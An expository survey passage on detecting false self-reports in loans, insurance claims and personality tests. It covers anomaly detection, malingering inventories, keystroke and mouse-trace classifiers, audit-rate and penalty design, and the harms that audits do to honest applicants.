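When people can gain false points only by lying, some will refuse to do it. Suppose 100 people apply for a loan. Forty have true scores between 30 and 60, another 40 are between 60 and 90, and 20 are above 90. Half of the people in each group never lie. With a cut-off of 60, the lender wrongly accepts 20 liars. With a cut-off of 90, it accepts none of those liars but refuses 20 honest people who deserved the loan. If three quarters of each group never lie, the lower cut-off leads to 10 mistakes and the higher one to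 30.

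## Detecting false reports from the submitted data

A stricter cut-off shuts out honest people because the lender can't distinguish a true score of 70 from a false one. Detection is an attempt to tell them apart. Some detectors look for answers that are unlikely or contradict each other. Others look at how the person gave the answers, such as how long they hesitated before typing. Other methods estimate how many of an organization's reports are false without identifying which ones.

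### Contradictory and unlikely answers

The simplest check looks for answers that can't all be true, such as an applicant aged 30 with 25 years of work experience. A lender can write rules like this by hand and apply them with little effort. They catch careless liars, but also honest people who typed 25 instead of 2.5. Asking applicants to correct the mistake lets honest people fix it, but also shows liars which answer to change.

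Anomaly detection measures how unusual a record is. Suppose a lender's honest applicants earn $3,000 a month on average, with a standard deviation of $800. Their rent is usually about 30% of their income, with a standard deviation of $150 around that figure. The lender flags anyone whose stated income is more than three standard deviations ($2,400) from the average, or whose rent is more than three standard deviations ($450) from 30% of their stated income.

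| Applicant | Stated income | Stated rent | Income, deviations from average | Rent, deviations from expected | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns $2,000, claims $6,000 | $6,000 | $600 | 3.8 | 8.0 | Yes |
| Earns $2,000, claims $3,000 | $3,000 | $600 | 0 | 2.0 | No |
| Same person, who also overstates rent | $3,000 | $900 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Honest, lives in an inherited house | $3,000 | $0 | 0 | 6.0 | Yes |
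| Honest, highly paid | $5,800 | $1,740 | 3.5 | 0 | Yes |

The person who earns $2,000 is 1.25 standard deviations below the average. Claiming $3,000 moves them to the average, so the lie makes their income look more ordinary. Comparing income with rent helps only if the applicant reports their true rent. In that case, the lender could catch the lie by lowering its limit to 1.9 standard deviations. But if honest incomes and rents follow a bell curve, that would raise the share of honest applicants it flags from about 0.5% to 11%.

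Zapzalka and colleagues show the same weakness in a simulation based on the age, sex, education and marital status of 30,000 real credit card customers. Some of the simulated loan applicants falsely claimed to have a job. They trained a detector on people who really had jobs, then used it to look for unusual records among everyone who claimed to have one. When the true share of false claims rose from zero to 20%, the detector's estimate of that share stayed about the same, because unemployed people who claim to have a job are similar in age and education to many people who do have one.

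Common lies are also hard to find by looking for outliers. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Who's Gaming the System?* that false records may not be outliers if gaming is widespread or changes the data only slightly. In Colombia, the 415,000 suspicious records stood out because they were so alike, and a search for rare records could easily have missed them.

### Questions designed to catch exaggeration

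Psychologists call the invention or exaggeration of symptoms feigning. Some tests for it include questions about symptoms that real patients seldom have, on the theory that people who are pretending will say yes to too many. The Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS) has 75 true-or-false questions of this kind. The Structured Interview of Reported Symptoms (SIRS) has 172 items and also compares reported symptoms with what the interviewer observes.

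The revised interview, the SIRS-2, rarely flags honest people but misses many who are feigning. Mazza, Orrù and colleagues (2019), in *Indicators to distinguish symptom accentuators from symptom producers*, quote a specificity of 94.3% and a sensitivity of 36.8% among psychiatric patients involved in legal cases. The original version had a specificity of 92.0% and a sensitivity of 47.4%. These figures probably come from Green, Rosenfeld and Belfi's 2013 comparison of the two versions. A later comparison on 263 criminal defendants also favoured the original, according to Palo Alto University's *SIRS-2 Not as Useful as SIRS for Identifying Feigned Psychopathology*.

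The publisher's product page, PAR's *SIRS-2*, gives a much higher sensitivity of 80%, with a specificity of 97.5%. Part of the difference may come from how researchers treat people whose interview result is indeterminate, since leaving them out gives a higher sensitivity than counting them as undetected. The original interview may also be less accurate than its manual suggests, since *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* reports that it flags more genuine patients than earlier estimates implied.

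Mazza and colleagues tested the SIMS on 132 Italians who were seeking compensation for psychological injury and had been diagnosed with adjustment disorder, a strong reaction to a stressful event such as a road accident. A psychiatrist and a psychologist judged whether each person's documents, interview behaviour and account of daily life fitted the diagnosis. They classed 49 people as consistent, 44 as exaggerating real symptoms and 39 as inventing them. The groups' average SIMS scores were 10.4, 16.5 and 23.2 respectively. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, four cut-offs from earlier research would give roughly these results.

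| Lowest score flagged | Consistent people flagged | Exaggerators flagged | Inventors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 22% | 70% | 94% |
| 17 | 6% | 50% | 85% |
| 19 | 2% | 36% | 77% |
| 24 | under 1% | 11% | 48% |

The exaggerators are harder to catch because more of what they say is true. Even the best results in the table may be optimistic, since the groups are based on expert opinion and the study left out 12 people the two experts could not agree on. Those people may also have been the hardest for the test to classify.

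Tests look more accurate when the honest participants are healthy. *The detection of malingering in whiplash-related injuries* describes an experiment by Giger and Merten in which healthy people answered two questionnaires honestly and then again while pretending to have a whiplash injury. The SIMS caught 80% of the false reports and a newer questionnaire caught 90%, and neither flagged an honest one. But healthy people have few symptoms to report, while an insurer has to distinguish false claimants from people who are in pain. Researchers still use this design. In *A simulation study on the utility of the Structured Interview*, Tam, Chang and Rosenfeld (2026) tested the SIRS-2 in Taiwan in a simulation with 143 nonclinical participants.

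### Machine learning on faked questionnaires

Researchers can also train a classifier to recognize faked answers if they have examples. Röhner, Thoss and Schütz (2022), in *Lying on the Dissection Table*, used seven earlier datasets from 1,039 people, nearly all students. Everyone first took personality tests honestly. The original researchers then randomly assigned each person to fake a high score, fake a low score or answer honestly again. The tests were short questionnaires and reaction-time tests, in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can.

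Röhner and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged people who were faking. Scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.98, and both extremes came from reaction-time tests. In the worst case, the classifier caught 44% of fakers, and 55% of the people it flagged were honest. Half of the sample was faking, so tossing a coin would have worked slightly better. In the best case, the classifier caught 97% of fakers and flagged no honest people. On average, the classifiers did better on questionnaires than on reaction-time tests.

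Faked low scores were much easier to detect than faked high ones. This may be because many honest people already score high. The average honest score on the self-esteem questionnaire was 23 out of 30, which left more room to go down than up. Job applicants usually want to look good, so their faking is harder to detect. The method may suit insurers better than employers, because insurers' applicants are more likely to exaggerate problems.

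Some participants received tips on how to fake a test, and others practised up to three times. Tips made people somewhat easier to catch, and practice made little difference. But Röhner and colleagues built the classifiers after the participants had finished, so nobody could have learned how to avoid them. The results therefore don't show that the classifiers would still work once people adapted to them.

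The signs of faking also changed between conditions. Among people faking a high score for conscientiousness, the most revealing item was about wasting time before settling down to work. After three practice attempts, it was an item about never getting organized. A classifier trained on one kind of faker may therefore fail to detect another kind.

An older method, the lie scale, checks for claims that seem too good to be true, but it can wrongly flag unusually conscientious people. Röhner and colleagues note that even the developers of one such scale strongly advise against using it to detect faking.

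Researchers seldom know which real applicants lied, so they can't measure a detector's sensitivity directly. Some instead use statistical models that treat faking as another trait affecting people's answers. *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* fits such a model to the personality tests of 3,046 people who applied for apprenticeships at a German financial organization. *Disentangling Qualitatively Different Faking Strategies in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* allows for people who fake in different ways, and *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* adds response times. An employer could use such a model to correct inflated scores without accusing anyone, but an honest candidate would still lose points if the model misclassified their good qualities as faking.

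### Timing, mouse and keyboard traces

There is only weak evidence that liars give themselves away through their behaviour, although people often believe they do. *Leveraging deep learning for the detection of socially desirable tendencies* cites a review by DePaulo and colleagues, which found that 158 possible signs of deceit had little or no connection with lying. Researchers have since tried to make the signs stronger by asking questions that liars haven't prepared for.

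Monaro, Galante and colleagues (2018), in *Covert lie detection using keyboard dynamics*, gave half of their participants a false identity card to memorize. Everyone then typed answers to 18 questions while a website recorded each keystroke. Some questions asked for facts on the card, such as the date of birth. Others asked for facts that truthful participants would know but liars had to work out from the card, such as their zodiac sign. The table shows the errors of the first 40 participants.

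| Type of question | Wrong answers from honest people | Wrong answers from liars |
|---|---|---|
| Visible facts, such as hair colour | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Facts on the card | 0 of 160 | 3 of 160 |
| Facts to work out from the card | 3 of 120 | 81 of 120 |

Liars also took longer to start typing. Classifiers trained on these 40 people correctly classified 90–100% of 20 new participants. In an online repeat with 151 people, the classifiers' accuracy was 86–91%.

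Most of this success came from counting wrong answers. When Monaro and colleagues removed the error count from the data, accuracy on the 20 new participants fell to about 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. A website can check whether a zodiac sign matches a date of birth without recording any keystrokes. The method is therefore largely a consistency check, with some extra information from timing.

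Liars could also easily prepare for the detector. Monaro and colleagues did not test people who knew how it worked, and they acknowledge that a question stops being useful once the liar expects it. An online applicant could write down the right zodiac sign beforehand. A fraud ring could use a program that types every answer at a normal speed.

A company usually has many honest customers and few known liars, so Monaro and colleagues also trained a detector only on honest people. It caught all 10 liars in the test group but also flagged 3 of the 10 honest people. The online repeat excluded anyone who used a phone or whose first language wasn't Italian, so it does not show how often the detector would flag them. The detector might also wrongly flag people who type slowly because of age or disability, and the zodiac question is unfair to people from cultures where few know their sign.

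Researchers have also tried to detect feigned depression from mouse movements. In *The Detection of Malingering* (Monaro, Toncini and colleagues, 2018), patients and healthy people used a mouse to answer 76 yes-or-no questions. The researchers told half of the healthy people to imagine claiming compensation and fake severe depression. They trained several classifiers on 60 people, and the best one correctly classified 96% of a second group.

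That second group had 27 people, so 96% means 26 correct answers. Only nine were liars, and a detector that catches three quarters of liars would still catch all nine in about one of every 13 such tests. Another nine were healthy people who truthfully said they weren't depressed, and an insurer wouldn't need to check them because they make no claim. When Monaro and colleagues used only patients and liars, accuracy was 89–94% on the 18 new people and 80–88% in repeated tests within the first group.

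The mouse movements contributed little to detection. Four of the six measures in the main classifier count how many symptoms a person reports, and the liars reported more than the patients did, by an average of 2.5 on ten simple questions about depression.

The other two measures are times, and they seem to have separated sick people from healthy ones more than liars from honest people. Healthy participants took about 4.0 seconds per question whether they lied or not, while patients took 6.6 seconds. All the patients were on medication, which may have slowed them down. A depressed person who exaggerates would probably also be slow and so escape detection, while a genuine patient who answers quickly could look like a liar.

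Monaro and colleagues argue that nobody could control so many measures at once, but they didn't test this with people who knew about the detector. Their simplest classifier labels people as liars if they report several symptoms and answer certain questions in less than about four seconds, so a liar who knew this could avoid the label by waiting longer before answering those questions.

Both studies date from 2018, and a newer model might detect more of the lies in the same recordings. But it would still be trained on recordings of people who lied because a researcher asked them to and had nothing to lose if caught. Someone whose income depends on the answer may be more nervous, whether or not they are lying, or may have rehearsed for weeks.

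### Finding the organizations that exaggerate most

An organization that submits thousands of reports leaves evidence that no single report contains. Medicare Advantage insurers, for example, submit their members' diagnoses to the government, which pays them more for members with certain diagnoses. Some insurers really do have sicker members, so the government can't identify false reports just by looking for the insurers that report the most illness.

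Chang and colleagues describe the problem with a model in which an insurer whose members have a true disease rate of *d*\* reports the rate *d* that maximizes

*R*(*d*) − *λc*(*d* − *d*\*).

Here *R* is the payment, *c* is the cost of exaggerating and *λ* measures how reluctant the insurer is to exaggerate. In the paper's example, the payment equals the reported rate and the cost is the square of the exaggeration, so an insurer adds 1/(2*λ*) to the true rate. Insurer A, with a *λ* of 10, adds 5 percentage points, and Insurer B, with a *λ* of 30, adds 1.7.

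| Insurer | True rate | Reported rate | Rate it would report for A's members |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 12% | 13.7% | 6.7% |

B reports more illness although A exaggerates three times as much. We can't tell from the reported rates alone how willing each insurer is to exaggerate, because nobody knows the true rates. But if both insurers had the same members, the one that reported more illness would be more willing to exaggerate. Chang and colleagues therefore train a model to predict how often each insurer would report a diagnosis for the same people, given their age, earlier illnesses and other recorded facts, and rank the insurers by these predictions.

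They tested this on simulated data with 20 organizations, where they knew which five exaggerated most. When the organizations served very different people, auditing the top seven in the ranking found 86% of the worst five on average, while an anomaly detector found 52%. Ranking organizations by reported rate could be worse than choosing at random, because the worst offenders in this simulation had the healthiest members. When all the organizations served similar people, the method that had worked best did no better than the anomaly detector.

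In the test on real data, Chang and colleagues ranked American states, not insurers or hospitals, by how readily doctors there diagnosed diabetes. They used the records of 37,893 people in traditional Medicare, where the government pays for care directly. States that ranked higher tended to have more for-profit healthcare providers, which researchers already suspected of exaggerating. But the strongest of these correlations was only 0.29. They compared the ranking with 104 statistics, and chance alone would make about five look significant at the usual 5% level.

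The ranking also counts every unexplained difference as gaming. An insurer that finds more real cases of diabetes through better screening would look more dishonest than one that misses them.

### Estimating how many reports are false

A false diagnosis has no effect on a person's later health, so Zapzalka and colleagues use later deaths to estimate how many diagnoses are false. Suppose that in honest data, 20% of people with a disease die within a year, compared with 5% of similar people without it. The disease adds 15 percentage points to the risk. Among one insurer's members, 14% of those diagnosed with the disease die, compared with 5% of the others, a difference of 9 points. The missing 6 points are 40% of 15, so about 40% of the insurer's diagnoses of this disease are false.

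Counting the deaths gives the same answer. Among 100 members with the diagnosis, 60 have the disease and 12 of them die. The other 40 do not have it and 2 of them die, for a total of 14 deaths. If the insurer prevents some cases by offering free gym memberships, fewer people will have the disease, but those who do will still have a 20% risk, so successful prevention is not counted as lying in the estimate.

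In real data, the effect of a disease can depend on a person's age and other illnesses. The general formula allows for this:

share of reported diagnoses that are false = (*τ′* − *τ*) / *δ′*.

In the formula, *τ* is the apparent effect of the diagnosis in the insurer's data, averaged over the members who have it on file. *τ′* is the effect predicted from the honest data for those members, and *δ′* is the effect predicted from the honest data for members without the diagnosis. The formula includes *δ′* because false diagnoses go to people who don't have the disease, so each one lacks the effect of a real diagnosis, which would average *δ′*.

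The method works for yes-or-no features and needs a set of honest data, from a time or place where nobody had a reason to lie. It assumes that the insurer never hides a real diagnosis and chooses at random which healthy members to misreport. It also assumes that the data include everything that affects both the disease and the risk of death, and that for people with the same recorded characteristics, the disease has the same effect in the honest data as in the submitted data.

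In the loan simulation, the method accurately estimated the share of false job claims, regardless of how many applicants had really found work. A comparison method based solely on how many people claimed a job was accurate only when nobody had changed their circumstances. But Zapzalka and colleagues generated the data to fit their assumptions, so the simulation shows only that the formula works when those assumptions are true.

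"Defending Classifiers Against False Information from Their Users" includes a test on real data, which compares people in traditional Medicare with 166,539 people who switched from it to a private insurer in 2019. Data on each person's earlier illnesses came from 2018 records, made before the private insurer could have altered them. The estimated share of false reports was close to zero for two diagnoses that don't affect payment and clearly above zero for two that do. One of the two that affect payment was malnutrition, which the government later removed from its payment formula. For the other, the share was also estimated separately for each of the four largest insurers and for all the rest combined, and there was clear evidence of false reports in two of these five groups.

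The results near zero are encouraging, because a method that counted every difference between insurers as lying would probably not have produced them. But the true rates are unknown, and the main comparison covered only four of more than 180 diagnoses. The method also works well only when the disease strongly affects the outcome. If the difference in death rates is uncertain by 3 percentage points, the estimated share of false reports is uncertain by 20 points when the disease adds 15 points to the risk of death, and by 100 points when it adds only 3.

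Better screening could still make an honest insurer look guilty. Suppose that half of its diagnoses are mild cases that traditional Medicare would have missed, with an 8% risk of death, and the other half have the usual 20% risk. The average is 14%, the same as in the example with 40% false diagnoses. Good treatment that keeps sick members alive would have a similar effect. The two diagnoses that don't affect payment can't rule this out, because insurers have more reason to look for diseases that raise their payments.

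The data assumed to be honest may also contain false reports. Zapzalka and colleagues assume that no one in traditional Medicare has a reason to misreport, but Chang and colleagues point out that healthcare providers there may gain by adding diagnoses. In the example, if 10% of the diagnoses in the supposedly honest data were false, the disease would seem to add 13.5 points to the risk instead of 15, and the estimate for the insurer would fall from 40% to 33%. A lender would have even more trouble finding honest data, since loan applicants have always had a reason to exaggerate their income.

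The method never labels an individual report as false, so it can't directly cause a false flag against a patient. It could still lead to an unfair investigation of an insurer, and Zapzalka and colleagues warn that some organizations lack the resources to defend themselves. A dishonest insurer that knew about the method could also lower the estimate by giving false diagnoses to people who already have a higher risk of death. In the example, if those people had a 15% risk of death instead of 5%, the estimated share of false diagnoses would fall from 40% to about 13%.

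## Audits and penalties

Unlike detection, audits usually cost too much to use on every report. But applicants who know they might be audited have to weigh that risk, so auditing a few reports can keep many other applicants honest.

### When lying stops paying

Suppose that acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant who would get nothing by telling the truth, and that lying takes no effort. The decision-maker audits a share *q* of reports. It refuses anyone it catches lying and charges them a fine of *c*, measured in the same units. A liar gets 1 with probability 1 − *q* and loses *c* with probability *q*, so the expected gain from lying is

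(1 − *q*) − *qc* = 1 − *q*(1 + *c*).

Lying therefore does not pay when

*q*(1 + *c*) ≥ 1.

An agency that can afford 100 audits and receives 500 suspicious reports can audit 20% of them. The fine must then be at least four times what acceptance is worth. At an audit rate of 50%, a fine equal to the value of acceptance would be enough, but at 5% it would have to be 19 times that value. With no fine, a liar risks only the refusal that an honest report would have received, so the agency would have to audit every report.

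### Which reports to audit

Without audits, an agency can remove every reason to lie only by ignoring people's answers. Audits let it keep using those answers, but it has to choose which reports to check. Estornell and colleagues call a report "suspicious" if it gets the applicant accepted and the agency can't rule out from its own records that the true answers would have led to rejection.

Suppose an agency accepts everyone with at least 50 points, which come partly from records and partly from applicants' answers. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 reach 50 on their records alone, so no lie could have helped them. Another 300 fall short even with their answers. The other 500 pass only because of their answers, so their reports are suspicious, though most may be honest. If the agency spreads 100 audits over these 500 reports, it needs a fine of 4. If it spreads them over all 700 accepted applicants,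 the audit rate falls to 14% and the fine has to be 6. If it spreads them over all 1,000 applicants, the fine has to be 9.

Estornell and colleagues proved that when a threshold decides who is accepted, the best policy is to audit all suspicious reports at the same rate. In their model, all false answers are equally easy to give, and every lie that reaches the threshold earns the same reward. A liar will therefore choose the answers least likely to lead to an audit. If the agency audited half of the suspicious reports at 30% and half at 10%, depending on the answers, liars would give the answers audited at 10%, and the fine needed to deter them would rise from 4 to 9. The exception is a report that cannot be true, which the agency should always audit.

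The "best" policy here is the one that leaves the smallest incentive to lie, not the one that catches the most liars. An agency with a good detector would catch more liars by auditing the reports with the highest suspicion scores, at least until applicants learned which answers to avoid. In the tax model in *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026), false reporting destroys about two thirds of the value of the data the authority uses to target audits.

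Finding the suspicious reports can be hard. If a score is a simple sum of points and any combination of answers is possible, the agency can replace every answer with the lowest-scoring one and see whether the applicant still passes. But if some combinations never occur, or the effect of one answer depends on another, the agency may have to search through every possible combination. Estornell and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard.

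Calculating how much incentive to lie remains is harder still. An applicant's chance of an audit depends on how many other people submit suspicious reports, so an exact answer requires adding up the probabilities of all the suspicious combinations. This can be intractable even with two applicants and a known audit policy. An agency that can recognize suspicious reports can still get a good estimate by simulating many groups of applicants and averaging the audit rate.

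Limited places also make it harder to choose a policy. Applicants don't know what score they will need, and when an audit removes a liar, the place goes to the next person on the list. Finding the best policy is then NP-hard even with four applicants. A simple alternative is to give everyone who wins a place the same chance of being audited. With *B* audits and *k* places, the incentive to lie is at most 1 − (1 + *c*)*B*/*k* higher than under the best policy. If this number is zero or less, there is no incentive to lie.

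If the agency audited 100 recipients of the roughly 800 housing units in Allegheny County, the audit rate would be 12.5%, and the fine for lying would have to be worth seven times as much as a home. Few homeless people could pay that. The agency could instead ban liars from the housing list, but a ban long enough to deter people might do more harm than the lies. If the only penalty were losing the unit, the agency would need to audit every recipient.

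### The lender with audits

In the earlier example of a lender with no checks, an applicant one point short of the threshold did best by inventing assets. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti use the same applicant to show the effect of audits. Acceptance is still worth 1, but the lender now imposes a penalty that makes being caught worth −1. Being caught therefore leaves the applicant 2 worse off than being accepted, so an audit rate of *q* lowers the expected payoff of a lie by 2*q*.

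| Route to the missing point | Cost with no audits | Cost with 5% audits | Cost with 40% audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Fake income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Raise income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Faking assets is still the cheapest route when the lender audits 5% of claims. At 40%, the applicant does best to earn the credential.

The break-even audit rate for assets solves 0.2 + 2*q* = 0.6, which gives 20%. For income, 0.3 + 2*q* = 0.6 gives 15%. The lender has to audit both at these rates, because if it audited only assets, the applicant would fake income for 0.3. In general, the applicant has no incentive to lie when the audit rate times the amount at stake is at least the saving from lying. The formula *q*(1 + *c*) ≥ 1 is the case where the lie is free and the applicant has no honest route, so the saving is 1.

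Applicants at other distances from the threshold need different audit rates. Someone half a point short would save only 0.2 by faking assets, so a rate of 10% is enough. The saving is largest for someone one and two thirds points short, for whom the credential would cost as much as acceptance is worth, and deterring that person takes a rate of 33%. For someone three points short, improving honestly would cost more than acceptance is worth, and faking assets would cost 0.6. A rate of 20% is enough to deter this applicant, who then gives up instead of improving.

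With audits, the lender no longer has to cut the weight on assets, which would deny honest savers credit. But a higher weight makes lying more tempting. If assets counted double, half a unit of false assets would make up the missing point at a cost of 0.1, and the break-even audit rate would rise from 20% to 25%. The lender therefore has to choose the weights and audit rates together.

The example assumes that a large lie is no easier to detect than a small one. If large lies are easier to detect, applicants may spread a lie over several answers. Suppose the lender catches 40% of people who fake a whole point on one feature, but only 10% of people who fake half a point. Someone who fakes half a point on each of two features then has a 19% chance of being caught, less than half the risk of faking a whole point on one.

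### Dividing audits between features

A real lender faces applicants who would save many different amounts by lying. Each increase in an audit rate deters the people whose saving was just too large for the old rate to deter them. Suppose that raising either rate by 5 percentage points always costs the same, and that the lender can afford five such increases.

| Rise in the audit rate | People it stops from faking assets | People it stops from faking income |
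|---|---|---|
| From 0% to 5% | 50 | 35 |
| From 5% to 10% | 40 | 25 |
| From 10% to 15% | 30 | 15 |
| From 15% to 20% | 20 | 5 |

The lender should take the five most effective steps, auditing assets at 15% and income at 10%, which deters 180 people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti proved that choosing the most effective steps gives the best division of audits in their model if each increase in a feature's audit rate deters no more people than the last, with people weighted by the damage their lies would do. The feature that allows the biggest lies is not necessarily the one to audit most.

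The principle fails if people can switch from one lie to another. Suppose the lender can audit only two of four self-reported features, and each applicant can fake either of two of those four.

| Features the applicant can fake | Number of applicants |
|---|---|
| Income or assets | 8 |
| Income or rent | 8 |
| Income or job history | 8 |
| Rent or job history | 10 |

Auditing only one feature deters nobody, since everyone has another way to cheat. More people can fake income than any other feature, but auditing income and any one other feature stops only 8 people, while auditing rent and job history stops 10. The lender therefore has to compare combinations of features, and if it could audit 15 out of 30, it would have about 155 million combinations to compare.

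Ebrahimi and Franceschetti proved that this problem is NP-hard in general. Part of the difficulty comes from the fixed limit on audits. If the lender can buy unlimited audits at a constant price each, and cares only about how many people it deters, a fast method finds the best policy. If there are only a few features, the lender can also compare all the options that matter.

### Claims that differ in size

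Auditing all suspicious reports at the same rate makes sense when every successful lie earns the same reward. But many benefit programs pay more to people who claim greater need. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies audits of such claims.

Suppose a benefit pays $100, $200 or $300, and a false claim costs a person $1,000 in repayments and fines if the agency catches it. Someone entitled to $100 gains nothing by claiming $200 if the audit rate for that amount is at least 10%, since 200 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. The rate has to be at least 20% for claims of $300.

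At exactly these rates, people entitled to $100 do equally well by lying or telling the truth. Das and colleagues assume that applicants will then do whatever is worst for the agency, so it has to audit slightly more often. A best audit rate may therefore not exist, because an agency just above the break-even rate could always save a little money by moving closer to it. They also found that, under certain conditions, an agency gains nothing by waiting to see the claims before it sets its rates.

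Another way to save audits is to give people with low scores a little more than they deserve. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, use the example of students who take an exam at home and report their own scores, from 0 to 1. The teacher can retest some of them in class. Everyone who reports less than a cut-off γ gets a grade of γ without a test. The chance of a retest for a higher report *r* is

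(*r* − γ) / (*r* + ξ),

where a student who lied gets a grade of −ξ. Suppose that γ is 0.5 and the worst grade is 0. A student who reports 0.8 then has a 37.5% chance of a retest. A liar who does so can expect 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, which is no more than an honest student is sure to get. If the teacher could give a grade of −1, a retest rate of 16.7% would be enough.

Meir and colleagues proved that no other method can require fewer retests than theirs without grading less accurately. The proof covers methods in which truth-telling is always a best choice, honest students never lose marks, and no grade is lower than −ξ. For the actual distribution of scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, retesting 20% of students would keep the average error below 5% of the grade, with no penalty worse than a zero.

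These results assume that a retest reveals a student's true ability, but an honest student can have a bad day and look like a liar. Meir and colleagues therefore also designed grades that don't depend on deciding who lied. In the simplest version, the chance of a retest equals the reported score *r*. Students who aren't retested get *r* + 0.25, and those who are get 0.75 less than twice their new score. A student whose average score is 0.6 gets an average grade of 0.61 by reporting 0.6 and 0.57 by reporting 0.8.

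Honesty is again the best choice, but half of all students now need a retest if abilities are evenly spread. Individual results can also be unfair. An honest student who reports 0.6 gets 0.85 without a retest, but only 0.45 with one, even if the retest score matches their report. The grade is close to the student's ability only on average, which would not help someone who applies for a loan once.

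### When audits accuse honest people

An audit of a loan or a benefit can go wrong too, for example if an employer gives an investigator the wrong salary. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and half are qualified. The other half cannot qualify honestly, but they can fake their assets at a cost of 0.2, with 2 at stake. The lender wrongly accuses and refuses 10% of the qualified people it audits.

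| Audit rate | Unqualified people accepted | Qualified people accused |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 0 |
| 20% | 400 | 10 |
| 39% | 305 | about 20 |
| 40% | 0 | 20 |
| 80% | 0 | 40 |

At a 40% audit rate, lying costs 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, so applicants no longer gain by it. Auditing more would only lead to more false accusations against honest people, so the lender should stop there. If the penalty put 20 at stake and the lender audited more than half of all applications, qualified people would stop applying because the risk of a false accusation would outweigh the value of the loan.

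Real applicants don't all stop lying at the same audit rate, partly because some have more to lose. If a lie saves 0.4, an audit rate of 20% deters someone with 2 at stake, but deterring someone with only 1 at stake takes a rate of 40%. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that it can be best to deter the people with the most to lose and tolerate some lying by the rest, so a lender that still finds liars may already be auditing enough.

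Honest people can lose even when an audit clears them, because they have to collect evidence. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) analyses this for people who claim shares of an estate too small to pay everyone. Under one ancient rule for two claimants, each extra dollar a person claims brings them 50 cents. People will then claim exactly what they are owed if proving a true dollar costs at most 50 cents and supporting a false one costs at least 50 cents. If proving a true dollar costs more than 50 cents, honest people claim less than they are owed. The same can happen with benefits if the paperwork for a claim costs more than the claim is worth.

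### Heavy penalties or frequent audits

Deterrence depends only on the audit rate times the amount at stake, so a lender can deter lying equally well with many audits and a light penalty or with few audits and a heavy one. The next table applies this to the last example, where the product must be 0.8. It assumes that auditing everybody would cost the lender as much as 150 wrong decisions, and that the harm to each wrongly accused person grows with the square of the amount at stake, so it is 1 when 2 is at stake and 4 when 4 is at stake.

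| Audit rate | Amount at stake | Honest people accused | Cost to the lender | Harm to the accused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 20% | 4 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 8% | 10 | 4 | 16 | 100 | 116 |
| 4% | 20 | 2 | 8 | 200 | 208 |

The lender's cost includes its audits and the qualified customers it wrongly refuses. Both fall as audits become rarer, so a lender that ignores the harm to the accused will choose the heaviest penalty the law allows. A social planner, who also counts that harm, would choose the 20% rate. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that this conflict exists whenever the harm grows faster than the penalty. With the squared harm used here, the planner's best penalty does not depend on how much people gain by lying, so if lying becomes more tempting, the planner should just audit more often.

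This conclusion depends on the assumption that the harm to each person grows faster than the penalty. If doubling the penalty only doubled the harm, the total harm would be the same in every row, and the planner would also choose the heaviest penalty. The assumption seems reasonable for poor applicants, since a $200 fine may be a nuisance, while a $2,000 fine could cause someone to lose their home.

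### Audits that lead people to improve

Audits can also encourage genuine improvement, as they did for the applicant who earned the credential. Estornell, Chen and colleagues, in *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification*, study a lender whose rejected applicants can either lie or make a real change. If the change costs *r*, it leaves the applicant with 1 − *r*, while a lie brings 1 − *q*(1 + *c*) on average. The applicant therefore prefers to improve when

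*r* ≤ *q*(1 + *c*).

An audit rate that is too low to deter everybody can still lead some people to improve. Suppose 1,000 applicants don't yet qualify, their costs of improving are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the fine is 1.

| Audit rate | People who improve | People who lie | Liars fined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 800 | 80 |
| 25% | 500 | 500 | 125 |
| 40% | 800 | 200 | 80 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

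The lender fines the most people when it audits at a moderate rate, which is high enough to catch many liars but too low to deter them. Estornell and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated applicants with four real datasets, including one from Lending Club. In their model, more audits and higher fines benefit the lender but hurt applicants on average, because applicants either pay more fines or spend more on improving.

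Auditing all accepted applicants at the same rate is best both for a lender that wants profit and for one that wants as many people as possible to improve. A lender may do even better by spending part of its audit budget on subsidizing improvement, for example through free financial advice. If it spends *b* of its budget *B* on subsidies, and this multiplies everyone's cost of improving by *s*(*b*), the best *b* maximizes (*B* − *b*)/*s*(*b*), provided that acceptance is worth the same to everyone.

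For example, suppose the budget is 9 and *s*(*b*) = 1/(*b* + 1). With no subsidy, the formula gives 9. If the lender spends 4 on subsidies, it gives 5 ÷ 0.2 = 25, so people whose improvement would have cost almost three times as much now prefer improving to lying. But this choice of *s* is generous, since the first unit of spending halves everyone's costs. Subsidies are worthwhile only if they reduce the cost of improving by at least as large a share as they take from the audit budget. A lender that spends half its budget on advice has to make improvement at least 50% cheaper.

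### Whether people know the audit rate and respond to it

The models above assume that the decision-maker announces an audit rate and keeps to it. This can be difficult because, if the policy works and everyone tells the truth, each audit costs money and finds nothing, so the decision-maker is tempted to stop. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) points out that deterrence therefore requires a binding commitment to carry out the audits, as well as fines that the decision-maker can collect.

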